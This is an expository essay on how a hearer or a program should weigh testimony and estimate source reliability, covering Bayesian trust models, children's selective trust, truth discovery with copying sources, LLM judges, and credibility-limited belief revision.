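Suppose h = 0.1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, and consider 1,000 cases. The statement is true in 100 of them. A reliable source says yes in 80 of these, and an unreliable source says yes in 10 of the other 20. The statement is false in the remaining 900 cases. A reliable source says no in 720 of these, and an unreliable source says yes in 90 of the other 180. The hearer gets a yes in 180 cases altogether. The statement is true in 90 of them and the source is reliable in 80, so her belief in the statement rises from 10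 to 50 per cent while her trust in the source falls from 80 to 44 per cent.

The general formulas are:

belief after a yes = h(r + a(1−r)) / (hr + a(1−r))

trust after a yes = hr / (hr + a(1−r))

If the hearer already thought the statement 90 per cent likely, a yes raises her belief to about 99 per cent and her trust to about 88 per cent. By the second formula, trust rises when h is greater than a and falls when h is smaller. In effect, the hearer compares how likely the statement was to be true with how likely an unreliable source was to make it.

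The likelihood ratio in this model is 1 + r/(a(1−r)), which is 9 for the numbers above. For the ratio to reach Yudkowsky's 9,000 with the same a, the hearer would have to be 99.98 per cent sure that the source was reliable.

No real source is perfect, and few answer at random. Bovens and Hartmann defend their model by arguing that a hearer who does not know which of these two kinds of source she faces treats its reports much as she would those of a partly reliable source. This defence works for single reports, but not for a source that contradicts itself. If a source answers yes, then no, then yes to the same question, it cannot be reliable in the model's sense, so trust drops to zero and belief returns to where it started. Turing's premise about his teacher had the same weakness.

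### Two witnesses, or one witness twice

A second yes can be worth a great deal or nothing. Starting again from h = 0.1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the model gives these results after two reports that agree:

| Where the second yes comes from | Likelihood ratio of both reports together | Belief in the statement | Trust in the first source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another, independent source | 81 | 90% | 80% |
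| The same source, answering afresh | 17 | 65% | 62% |
| A copy of the first answer | 9 | 50% | 44% |

When two independent sources say yes, the hearer multiplies 9 by 9. If the statement is false, both sources must be unreliable and both must happen to say yes, which has a probability of only 1 per cent. If one source gives both answers, its unreliability makes both worthless, so the probability of two false yeses is 5 per cent. A copy always matches the original, whether the original was right or wrong, so it adds no evidence, and twenty websites that reprint one news agency's story count as one report.

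The middle row applies only if an unreliable source answers afresh, tossing its coin again each time. In that case, getting the same answer twice is mildly reassuring. But a person with a fixed false belief, or a liar who remembers his story, gives the same answer every time, so asking again provides no new evidence.

The second source's independent agreement also fully restores trust in the first source, which had fallen by 36 percentage points after its surprising answer. McGrew (2025) makes the general point in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that agreement between independent witnesses can restore credibility that one of them had lost.

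Bovens and Hartmann discuss "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses may deserve more confidence than a plausible one. Their model can produce this effect if unreliable witnesses pick an answer at random. Suppose each of two strangers has an even chance of being reliable. If both say that a getaway car was green, one of ten equally common colours, the hearer should be 93 per cent sure. If both say that its number plate ended in 47, one of a hundred possible endings, she should be 99 per cent sure, although the prior probability was ten times lower. This is because two people who are guessing are much less likely to name the same two digits than the same colour.

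To get these results, the hearer has to remember each report. A simpler method is to store only her current belief and trust, and to treat them as independent starting values when the next report arrives. After a second yes from the same source, this shortcut puts belief at 72 per cent instead of 65. If the source says yes and then no, the shortcut leaves belief at 28 per cent and trust at 44. If it says no and then yes, they end up at 16 and 15. The full calculation gives a belief of 10 per cent and a trust of zero in either order. Merdes and colleagues don't consider this dependence on order rational, but they think people can hardly avoid it, because remembering every past report and recalculating is unrealistic. A program that keeps its *Teacher says* lines can more easily avoid it, because it can recalculate from them.

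### Improbable is not the same as suspicious

In the model, trust depends on how h compares with a, and an unreliable source is not always especially likely to make an improbable statement. McGrew's example is a fair lottery. Suppose it has a million tickets and a witness reports that number 482,113 won. The prior probability was one in a million, but a witness who made up a number would also have had a one-in-a-million chance of naming this one. Trust therefore stays at 80 per cent, and belief rises from one in a million to about 80 per cent.

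If the witness says that he himself won, the prior probability is still one in a million. But unreliable people may make that claim more often than that. If one in 10,000 of them would, the hearer's belief in the claim and her trust in the witness are both about 4 per cent after she hears it.

Robert Fogelin argued that a low prior probability can by itself make testimony unbelievable. His example was Henry, who keeps telling people about his meetings with celebrities. McGrew (*Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, 2012) replies that the number of stories is crucial, because the meetings, if they happened at all, happened independently of one another. The Bovens–Hartmann model supports her. If each story has a prior of 10 per cent and the other numbers stay as before, trust in Henry falls from 80 per cent to 44 after one story, 14 after two and 3 after three.

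### Should a surprising claim cost its source trust?

Fricker advised hearers not to trust a speaker less merely because his claim is hard to believe. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a hearer should trust the speaker less whenever h, the prior probability of the claim, is below a, the probability that an unreliable source would assert it. In most of the 180 cases where the hearer gets a yes, the source is unreliable, so a hearer who still gave each source an 80 per cent chance of being reliable would trust them too much.

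Fricker's advice does guard against counting the same surprise twice. A hearer might lower her trust in a source to 44 per cent because its claim is odd, then use the lower figure to decide how far to believe that same claim. Her belief in it would be 22 per cent instead of 50. The formula for belief already accounts for the oddness through h, so r must be her trust before the source spoke. She should use the lower figure only for the source's later statements.

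Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, defend the loss of trust from more general premises. They consider an agent that receives a message together with a description of how the source produces its messages. If the agent trusts the description completely, only the likelihood ratio matters, and it makes no difference whether the message is common or rare. Noor and Yang drop this one requirement and keep their other conditions for Bayesian reasoning. They prove that such an agent still follows Bayes' rule, but applies it to a mixture:

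probability of the message = τ × (probability under the description) + (1−τ) × (probability under some alternative)

Here τ is the agent's degree of trust. The Bovens–Hartmann formula has the same form, with a perfect source as the description and a random one as the alternative.

Rarity matters when the source may be faulty. Suppose a weather service says that it issues ordinary warnings before 90 per cent of storms and on 10 per cent of other days, and red warnings before 0.9 per cent of storms and on 0.1 per cent of other days. Both have a likelihood ratio of 9. A hearer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the feed is faulty, in which case it puts out each kind of warning at random on 1 per cent of days. Starting from even odds, an ordinary warning makes her 90 per cent sure of a storm, but a red one makes her only 83 per cent sure, because a larger share of red warnings would come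 from the fault. Noor and Yang give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so unusual that the recipient may reasonably suspect a scam.

The case against lowering trust is that the hearer measures surprise by her own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the statement she thought only 10 per cent likely was true. Her trust in the source then fell to 44 per cent even though it had told her the truth. If it next makes a claim on another subject about which she has no opinion, she will be 72 per cent sure of the claim, when she would have been 90 per cent sure before. A hearer who starts with more mistaken beliefs therefore learns less from the people who could correct them.

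A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson makes the danger worse. It allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, so a hearer who distrusts a source enough takes its statements as evidence for the opposite. Suppose her average estimate of a source's accuracy is two-thirds, with high accuracies more probable than low ones (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1). The source then makes two statements on separate subjects, each of which she thinks 10 per cent likely. Her estimate falls to 55 per cent and then to 45. Once it is below 50 per cent, anything the source says becomes less believable to her. If she was wrong on both subjects, two true statements have led her to treat an honest expert as a source that is usually wrong. Merdes and colleagues call it problematic that a hearer's prior beliefs can decide whether a report counts for a claim or against it.

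Neither side's argument refutes the other's. A hearer who never lowered her trust in a speaker because of what he said would have to keep believing a man who told her that the Earth was flat and that he had met Napoleon. But how much trust she loses depends on h, and her trust hardly changes when h is close to a. The harm comes from setting h too low on subjects she knows little about.

### What people do

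Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge sources by what they say. They wrote short texts that combined an expected or unexpected claim with a reliable or unreliable source. In one text, Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either plenty to drink or Valium for a severe cough. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) list the other texts in a preliminary report with the same title, including one in which a retired meteorologist or a five-year-old with a toy weather station reported the highest June temperature in Stockholm.

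Each participant saw only one of the four combinations, on several topics. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after they learned who had made it. In another, 131 people rated how reliable the source was before and after they read the claim. Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments with 79 new participants each, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

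| Average change on the 10-point scale | First sample | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim from a reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim from an unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in a source after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in a source after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

Seven of the eight changes were clear by the researchers' statistical standard. The exception was the −0.20, whose plausible range was −0.64 to +0.22, so the repeat neither confirmed nor refuted the fall in trust. The claims may partly explain this result. Before they heard of any source, participants in the first sample rated the unexpected claims 2.96 out of 10 for convincingness on average, while those on Mechanical Turk rated them 4.31. A rating is not a probability, but on the Bovens–Hartmann model too, a claim that seems nearly as likely as not should reduce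 trust in its source only slightly.

A third experiment, with 416 people, included no questions about reliability. Participants read that Michael had told someone else about the cough remedy and had later told them that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the claim about Fluentem. Across all the topics, the second claim scored 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. People therefore seem to adjust their trust without prompting and apply it to a source's next claim, though the effect was small.

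Collins and colleagues take the drop in belief after an unreliable source's claim as support for Olsson's model, because in the Bovens–Hartmann model a worthless source leaves belief unchanged. But participants first read the claim with no source, and they may have given it some of the trust people give by default to anything in print. When they learned that it came from a drug addict, they could have withdrawn that trust without treating his word as evidence against the claim.

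### What happens to simulated hearers

Computer simulations can show whether this habit brings hearers closer to the truth, because the programmer knows which claims are true. Merdes and colleagues gave simulated hearers ten reports from a single source and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings. Some hearers used the step-by-step shortcut for the Bovens–Hartmann model, and others used it for Olsson's. A third group assumed throughout that the source was right 66 per cent of the time. When the hearers started with no opinion about the claim, all three groups were about equally accurate, so the first two gained almost nothing by adjusting their trust in the source.

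Merdes and colleagues then told the hearers how often claims of this kind were true. This helped Olsson's hearers when the source was usually wrong. But they did worse than without the information when the source was very accurate and nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false. They relied so heavily on what they expected that they virtually ignored the reports.

In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) put 30, 60 or 90 of these hearers in a network. Over 50 rounds, each hearer occasionally received evidence about a single claim, and some passed on their opinions once they were more than 80 per cent sure. Every hearer had a double that received the same evidence but talked to nobody. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9 per cent sure that the claim was true and another was equally sure that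 it was false.

Among the doubles, groups with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups that adjusted their trust did, even though their members had never spoken to each other. A little misleading evidence early on can give a hearer a false belief, and she then discounts later good evidence because it conflicts with that belief. Communication made polarisation more common, and the two causes together could have more effect than the sum of each alone, especially in larger networks. The two strategies again differed little in average accuracy. According to *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), hearers with fixed trust learn slowly but eventually reach the truth if they trust a source that is right more often than not. Hearers who adjust their trust become confident sooner, but some of them get stuck on the wrong answer.

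These hearers lost trust in a source because of what it said. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes a model by O'Connor and Weatherall in which simulated scientists discount a colleague's evidence according to how far the colleague's opinion is from their own. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) reports that false beliefs became more common as this discount grew steeper. They were also more common when scientists treated distant colleagues' evidence as pointing the other way than when they ignored it. The discount was an assumption of the model and did not follow from Bayes' rule, so the result bears on mistrust of people who disagree, whatever its cause.

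*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) contrasts judging a source by the hearer's expectations with judging it by outcomes. The makers of a pregnancy test judge it by outcomes when they compare its results with who turns out to be pregnant. A hearer who lowers her trust only when a claim has proved false cannot lose trust in a source for correcting her. But she has to wait for the outcome, and for some claims, such as those about who killed President Kennedy, there may never be an outcome that everybody accepts.

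## How can an agent find out which sources are reliable?

If an agent can check a source's claims, it can judge the source by counting how many prove true and how many prove false. It can do this with a weather forecaster, or with a colleague who says when the shops open.

### Keeping count

The plain share of true statements is a poor estimate when the record is short. A source that has made one statement, and got it right, would score 100 per cent. Suppose instead that the hearer starts by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally probable, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and applies Bayes' rule to each result. After k true statements out of n, her average estimate is

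(k + 1) / (n + 2)

An agent can estimate a source's reliability as the share of its statements that were true, counting one true and one false statement that every source starts with. The estimate is 1/2 before any results, 2/3 after one true statement, 10/12 (0.83) after 9 true statements out of 10, and 0.89 after 90 out of 100. Its standard deviation falls from about 0.10 after ten statements to 0.03 after a hundred. A program needs to store only two numbers per source, and the order of the results makes no difference.

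The agent needs a separate record of each source's right and wrong answers for each subject. Suppose Anna has been right 9 times out of 10 about trains and once out of 10 about politics. A single record of 10 out of 20 puts her estimated reliability at 0.5, so a machine that asked her yes-or-no questions would ignore her on both subjects. Separate records put it at 0.83 on trains and 0.17 on politics.

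A source's record on a narrow subject contains few results, and its record on a new subject contains none. Hu and Ho (2024), in *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility*, model a listener who has some experience of one food, such as broccoli, and none of another, such as avocado. She hears a source rate how healthy broccoli is, compares the rating with her own experience, and infers how much the source knows and whether it is trying to be informative. In the model, these two traits carry over to avocado but bias does not, since a person with a reason to promote one food may have no reason to promote the other. In simulations, a listener whose experiences of the familiar food had all been good gave more credibility to a source that gave it the top rating, while a listener with mixed experiences gave more credibility to a source that gave it a middling one. A listener whose experience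 of broccoli is unrepresentative will therefore trust the wrong sources about avocado too.

A source can also be highly accurate but uninformative. In a desert where it rains on 5 days in 100, a forecaster who always predicts dry weather is right 95 per cent of the time. But his forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1, because he makes the same forecast whether the day will be wet or dry. To use a source's statements properly, a hearer has to count its errors separately for true and false claims, which in this case means for wet and dry days.

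### What children keep track of

People begin keeping such records very young. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to one person who named things correctly and another who named them wrongly. The children could then learn the names of unfamiliar objects from either person. Those who had consistently identified the reliable or the unreliable speaker across two tasks preferred the new names given by the reliable one. The others showed no preference.

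Children who prefer someone who is always right over someone who is always wrong might be trusting anyone who has been right at least once, distrusting anyone who has been wrong at least once, or comparing how often each person errs. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) separated these strategies by making some speakers only partly accurate. In their first experiment, 21 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds watched films in which two women named four familiar objects, such as a spoon or a ball. The women then gave conflicting names to odd objects, such as a toilet flapper, and the children chose whom to ask and whom to believe. A second experiment added the last pair in the table.

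| Accuracy of the two speakers | Three-year-olds prefer the more accurate one | Four-year-olds prefer the more accurate one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | Yes | Yes |
| 100% and 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 75% and 0% | No | Yes |
| 75% and 25% | No | Yes |

Four-year-olds seem to compare error rates. Three-year-olds behave as if a single mistake disqualifies a speaker, so they can't choose between two speakers who have each made one. When one speaker is right 4 times out of 4 and the other once, the formula above gives estimates of 0.83 and 0.33. When one is right 3 times out of 4 and the other never, it gives 0.67 and 0.17. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, but the three-year-olds picked the more accurate speaker only in the first. They were applying something like Turing's premise that everything the teacher says is true, which one false statement refutes.

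An adult would also ask why the speaker was wrong. *Children's Selective Learning from Others* (Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill, 2010) reviews experiments on whether children do the same, and the results conflict. In one, a speaker misnamed objects while wearing a blindfold. The three- and four-year-olds understood that the blindfold had caused her mistakes, but they showed no sign of excusing her once she had taken it off. In another experiment, someone had to identify a toy hidden in a tunnel. Children were much more willing to believe a speaker who had earlier got the colour wrong after only feeling the toy than one who had got it wrong after looking at it.

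Nurmsoo and colleagues suggest that children may be stricter about words because a wrong word does lasting harm, whereas nobody needs to know about the toy after the game. Two speakers may also be harder to follow than one. A program could avoid the blindfold mistake by recording the conditions of each error. Four wrong names out of four give an estimated reliability of 1/6, but if the speaker was blindfolded for all four, the program has no record of the speaker's reliability when able to see, and its estimate for that condition should still be 1/2.

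Children distinguish between different abilities. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe an experiment in which children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at mending them. The children went to the first to learn what a toy was called and to the second to have it repaired.

Children also respond to traits that have little to do with accuracy, such as attractiveness, group membership and age (*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*). Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined 51 studies in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* and found medium-to-large preferences both for informants who knew more and for those with positive social characteristics. A machine that learned whom to trust by imitating people would presumably pick up both preferences.

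The youngest children seem especially inclined to trust spoken testimony. Jaswal and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, had three-year-olds look for a sticker after an experimenter had either told them the wrong place or marked it with an arrow. Every child was fooled the first time. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to search in the other place, but those who heard the false statement kept believing it. So a three-year-old who can prefer the more reliable of two speakers may still believe an unreliable one when nobody contradicts the speaker. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds judged robots and voice assistants by their past accuracy but generally trusted humans, including inaccurate ones.

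### Learning from a source known to be useless

Adults can know how reliable a source is and still give it the wrong weight. *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, a study in *eLife*, tested this by telling people each source's accuracy in advance. The 204 participants in its main experiment chose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary slot machines. In each pair, one machine paid out on 75 per cent of plays and the other on 25 per cent, and participants had to work out which was better. They never saw whether they had won. Instead, one of three computer characters reported the result. The three-star character always told the truth, the two-star character did so 75 per cent of the time and the one-star character 50 per cent. Before the game, the researchers explained these ratings and quizzed participants on them. They also paid a bonus that depended on actual wins.

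If a player knew the two payout rates, a reported win from the three-star character would be evidence that she had picked the better machine, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio would be 0.625/0.375, or about 1.7, for the two-star character. It would be 1 for the one-star character, because someone who lies at random half the time is equally likely to report a win whatever happened.

Players gave more weight to reports from more reliable characters, but they still gave some weight to worthless reports. The researchers fitted a model to measure how strongly one report pushed a player towards or away from the machine she had just chosen. On average the push was about 1.5 for the three-star character, 0.45 for the two-star and 0.23 for the one-star. Players learned about a sixth as much from worthless reports as from perfect ones, and made worse choices as a result.

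When an unreliable character reported a win, players tended to choose that machine again, but the study found no clear effect when the same character reported a loss. Players may have believed the flattering reports and dismissed the others as lies. A tendency to repeat choices regardless of feedback could produce some of this pattern, but it didn't produce all of it in the researchers' simulations. Players learned more from the three-star character if a one-star character had given the previous report on the same pair of machines.

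The main result is weaker evidence than it looks that people learn from feedback they know to be worthless. The instructions told participants that the one-star character lied half the time but didn't explain that this made its reports random, and some participants may not have realized it. An earlier experiment with 104 people found no learning from such a character. Those players dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three pairs, so they had more attention left to work out that the reports were random. A program that stores a reliability of exactly 0.5 for a source's yes-or-no reports avoids this problem, because under Bayes' rule those reports don't change its beliefs.

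### When nobody has the answers

The slot-machine players had the reliability figures handed to them, and the children already knew what a spoon was. Often a hearer has several sources that disagree and no way to check any of them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with this problem in patients' records, where observers make mistakes and the true response may not be available. Their method estimates the answers and the observers' error rates together:

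1. Guess the answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each source against the guessed answers, counting separately how often it gives each answer for each supposed truth.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the sources that scored well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

This looks like pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps, but agreement between sources does carry information about accuracy. Take yes-or-no questions and sources that are equally accurate whichever answer is true. Two sources with reliabilities a and b, whose errors are independent, agree when both are right or both are wrong. It follows that

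2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose we don't know any of the correct answers, but we know that A and B agree 74 per cent of the time, A and C 66 per cent, and B and C 62 per cent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a is the fraction of the time A is right, multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C.

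The equations have a second solution, in which the three sources are right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. Sources this unreliable would agree with each other exactly as often as the fairly reliable ones in the first solution, so the method has to assume that sources are mostly better than chance. Starting from a majority vote makes that assumption.

Independent errors are a more troublesome assumption. Suppose three sources answer five questions:

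| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no |

Measured against the majority vote, A and B score 5 out of 5 and C scores 3. With a uniform prior, these scores become reliabilities of 6/7, 6/7 and 4/7. The odds in favour of "yes" on question 4 are then 6 × 6 × 3/4, or 27 to 1. Further rounds lower these odds only a little, and the program ends up assigning a probability of about 95 per cent to C being wrong on both disputed questions.

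But if B copied A's answers and C is right every time, then C should score 5 out of 5, and A and B should each score 3. The program has the ranking backwards, and repeating the steps doesn't correct it, because B's agreement with A keeps A's score high.

If the program discovers the copying and removes B, it should be undecided between A and C, because they disagree on two questions and neither has a better record. It needs outside evidence to choose between them. Suppose it can check question 4 and finds C right. If it also takes the three undisputed answers as correct, A's record is 3 out of 4 and C's is 4 out of 4. The odds on question 5 are then 2.5 to 1 in C's favour, which gives C about a 71 per cent chance of being right.

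A few checked answers can therefore be more useful than many unchecked votes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) studied LLM judges, which are language models that grade other text. It found that using checked answers to estimate every judge's errors usually worked better than using them to pick the most accurate judges and dismiss the rest. A source with known faults is still informative. For example, a source that is always wrong about yes-or-no questions is as useful as one that is always right, once the hearer knows it is always wrong.

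### Detecting copies

Computer scientists call the search for true values among conflicting sources truth discovery, and some of their methods test directly for copying between sources. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, start from the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two good sources will often give the same right answer but will rarely give the same wrong one by chance. A shared wrong answer therefore suggests copying, as it does when two pupils hand in the same peculiar mistake.

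In one example, five websites list where five database researchers work. Only the first site is right about all five researchers. The fourth and fifth sites copied from the third, with occasional errors.

| Website | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Site 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Site 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
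| Site 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Site 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. If the program ignores sites 4 and 5, the vote is right for everyone except Carey, for whom the other three sites each give a different answer. By then site 1 has the best record, so the program uses its answer for Carey, which is correct.

Dong and colleagues decide which sites to ignore by using Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is that one of two sources copies from the other. Suppose that sources working alone are wrong 20 per cent of the time, that every question has ten possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80 per cent of its entries. Their formula then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 for each shared true answer and by about 40 for each shared false answer, and divides them by 5 for each disagreement. Sites 3 and 4 share two true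 answers and three false ones, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 94,000. Sites 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, which cuts the odds to about 7 per cent of their starting value.

The calculation depends on knowing which answers are false, but the purpose of detecting copying was to find that out. The program therefore again estimates the copying, the true answers and the sources' accuracy in turn, repeating until the estimates settle. Dong and colleagues report that this significantly improved accuracy on both artificial and real data. The first guess matters, however. With the settings above, a program that started by treating the majority answers as certainly true would count "MSR" for Dewitt and "Google" for Halevy as errors shared by sites 1 and 2. It would then raise the odds of copying between these two honest sites 78-fold, but between sites 3 and 4 only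 2.5-fold.

Copying is much harder to detect on yes-or-no questions, because each question has only one possible wrong answer. The model of Dong and colleagues requires at least two. If one applied its formula to A, B and C anyway, a shared false answer would multiply the odds of copying by 4.2 instead of 40. And as long as the program treated the majority answer as true, it would find no shared false answers between A and B.

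Even when two sources are clearly connected, the program still has to determine which one copied. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests comparing each source's accuracy on the entries the two share with its accuracy on the rest. A website that is excellent on the shared entries but poor on the rest probably took the shared ones from somewhere else. Two websites may also have copied from a third that is missing from the program's data. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) therefore points to other evidence, such as who follows and reposts whom on Twitter, which the program can use without first determining which statements are true.

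Sources can also share mistakes without copying one another. Two pupils with the same textbook will repeat its misprints. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine LLM judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, because the judges tended to go wrong on the same items. On one of its four sets of test questions, the Dawid–Skene method did worse than a simple majority vote. Choosing judges from different developers helped little, since models from the same family were only slightly more alike in their errors than models from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes this dependence in the calculation rather than assuming that judges err independently. A program can then give less weight to judges that tend to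 make the same mistakes, but when all the judges make the same mistake, their answers alone cannot reveal it.

### Teachers who vouch for themselves

A teacher can also tell the machine that she is reliable, but an unreliable teacher would probably say the same. If honest people and swindlers are equally likely to say "You can trust me", the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the hearer's confidence. If 60 per cent of honest people say it and 90 per cent of swindlers do, a hearer who was 80 per cent sure that the speaker was honest should drop to about 73 per cent.

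Yudkowsky's AI relies on its programmers' word that their word is reliable. He thought this circularity harmless if the statements are true. If the programmers affirm a hundred claims with 95 per cent confidence and 95 turn out to be right, their assurance that they are reliable was, in his words, "circular, but correct". He was right, but the AI learns that the assurance was correct from the hundred results. If it had checked none of them, it could not have distinguished these programmers from others who gave the same assurance and were right half the time.

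Philosophers have argued over the same circularity, mostly about the senses. William Alston argued in 1986 that nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on perception, but that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. Jonathan Vogel replied in 2000, in effect, that this makes reliability too easy to prove. He imagined a driver who has never checked her fuel gauge. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. The gauge ends up with a perfect record, but so would a broken one. A machine makes the same mistake when it scores a teacher against answers it learned from that teacher, as does the Dawid–Skene method when it counts B's copies in A's favour.

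Michael Bergmann proposed in 2004 that using a source to support its own reliability is harmful only if the believer already doubts the source or ought to. Thomas Reid had made this point about testimony two centuries earlier, remarking that it would be ridiculous to settle a doubt about a man's honesty by asking him. Likewise, Yudkowsky's AI could take its programmers' word that they were reliable only until it had its own reason to doubt them.

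In his numerical example, the AI reads widely about human nature and concludes that there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers have vastly overstated their confidence in everything, including their own reliability. He wrote that their word can then never make it more than 99.8 per cent sure of anything. The exact ceiling depends on the claim. If unreliable programmers affirm things at random, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, the AI could reach 99.9 per cent on a claim it had thought as likely as not, but only 99.1 per cent on one it had thought 10 per cent likely. More affirmations from the same people don't raise the ceiling, because the same doubt applies to all of them. Evidence from elsewhere can raise it. For example, an independent observation with a likelihood ratio of 10 would take the AI from 99.8 to 99.98 per cent.

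The programmers might try to avoid the ceiling by writing a belief straight into the program, with no record that it came from them. Yudkowsky thought this would only postpone the problem, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would eventually realise who wrote its source code.

Teachers might also be tempted to overstate their confidence so that the AI takes an important claim seriously. Suppose they label claims "99 per cent certain" when they are only about 80 per cent sure. The AI can count how often claims with that label prove true, as it can with any other signal. If 4 of the first 20 are false, the label is very unlikely to be accurate, because with accurate labels and independent errors, fewer than one in 20,000 such sets would contain 4 or more false claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI will sooner or later read "99%" as meaning 80%.

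The programmers then have no way to label a claim when they really are 99 per cent sure of it. The odds should be 99 to 1, but the AI will assign 4 to 1. Writing "99.9%" would work only until the AI had counted how often those claims were true as well. Yudkowsky advised programmers to state their doubts and alarm accurately, since a programmer's visible nervousness about a plan is already evidence that something may be wrong with it.

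## How can an agent accept only the part of a statement that its source is competent to judge?

Suppose a doctor examines a patient's throat and tells her, "You have an infection, and it won't rain this afternoon." The patient has good reason to believe the first half and hardly any to believe the second. She could keep separate estimates of the doctor's reliability on illness and on weather, but she would still need a way to split a sentence that covers both. Logicians and computer scientists have worked on this problem within the theory of belief revision, in which an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't, rather than assigning it a probability.

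### The newest statement always wins

The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who introduced it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences.

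An AGM agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. K stands for the set of those beliefs, and K * p for the agent's beliefs after it has revised them to take in the sentence p. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, list six basic conditions, or postulates, for such a revision. Under one of them, an agent whose beliefs don't contradict p simply adds p and its consequences, and gives up nothing. Another is the success postulate:

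p is in K * p

In words, the agent always believes the new information.

One way to carry out a revision is to rank states. A state is a complete description of the facts that matter, so the patient has four to consider. Suppose she ranks them like this before the doctor speaks:

| Plausibility | States |
|---|---|
| Most plausible | well, rain |
| Less plausible | ill, rain; well, dry |
| Least plausible | ill, dry |

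She believes whatever is true in all the states she considers most plausible, so at this point she believes that she is well and that it will rain. When she hears a new sentence, she rules out every state in which it is false and keeps the most plausible of the rest. The doctor's sentence is true only in the "ill, dry" state, so she comes to believe both that she is ill and that it will stay dry.

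The success postulate requires an agent to believe whatever it is told, no matter who says it. If the doctor predicts a dry afternoon, a passer-by predicts rain and a child predicts a dry afternoon, the patient has to believe each of them in turn. The postulate even takes priority over consistency. An AGM agent that is told "it will rain and it won't rain" has to believe it, and therefore has to believe every other sentence too, because a contradiction entails everything.

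The postulate is much more reasonable when the new information is something the agent has observed, such as the doctor speaking. Turing's machine could safely add *Doctor says that it will stay dry* to its store. The difficulty is in drawing a conclusion about the weather from that sentence.

### Credible sentences

Hansson and colleagues gave up the success postulate and kept as many of the other AGM postulates as they could. In their credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set C of credible sentences. It revises its beliefs by p in the AGM way if p is in C, and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

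An agent could decide which sentences belong in C in several ways. For instance, it could keep a list of core beliefs and count a sentence as credible unless it contradicts them. Whatever the method, the agent should not assume that two credible sentences are credible together, because "it will rain" and "it won't rain" may each be credible. Hansson and colleagues think it plausible, though, that whatever follows from a credible sentence is also credible.

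The set contains only sentences, so the agent judges a statement the same way whoever says it. If it finds "there is a living dinosaur in Australia" incredible, it will reject the claim from both a palaeontologist and her four-year-old son. If "this fossil is 70 million years old" is in the set, it will believe either of them. A programmer could fix this by giving each speaker a separate set.

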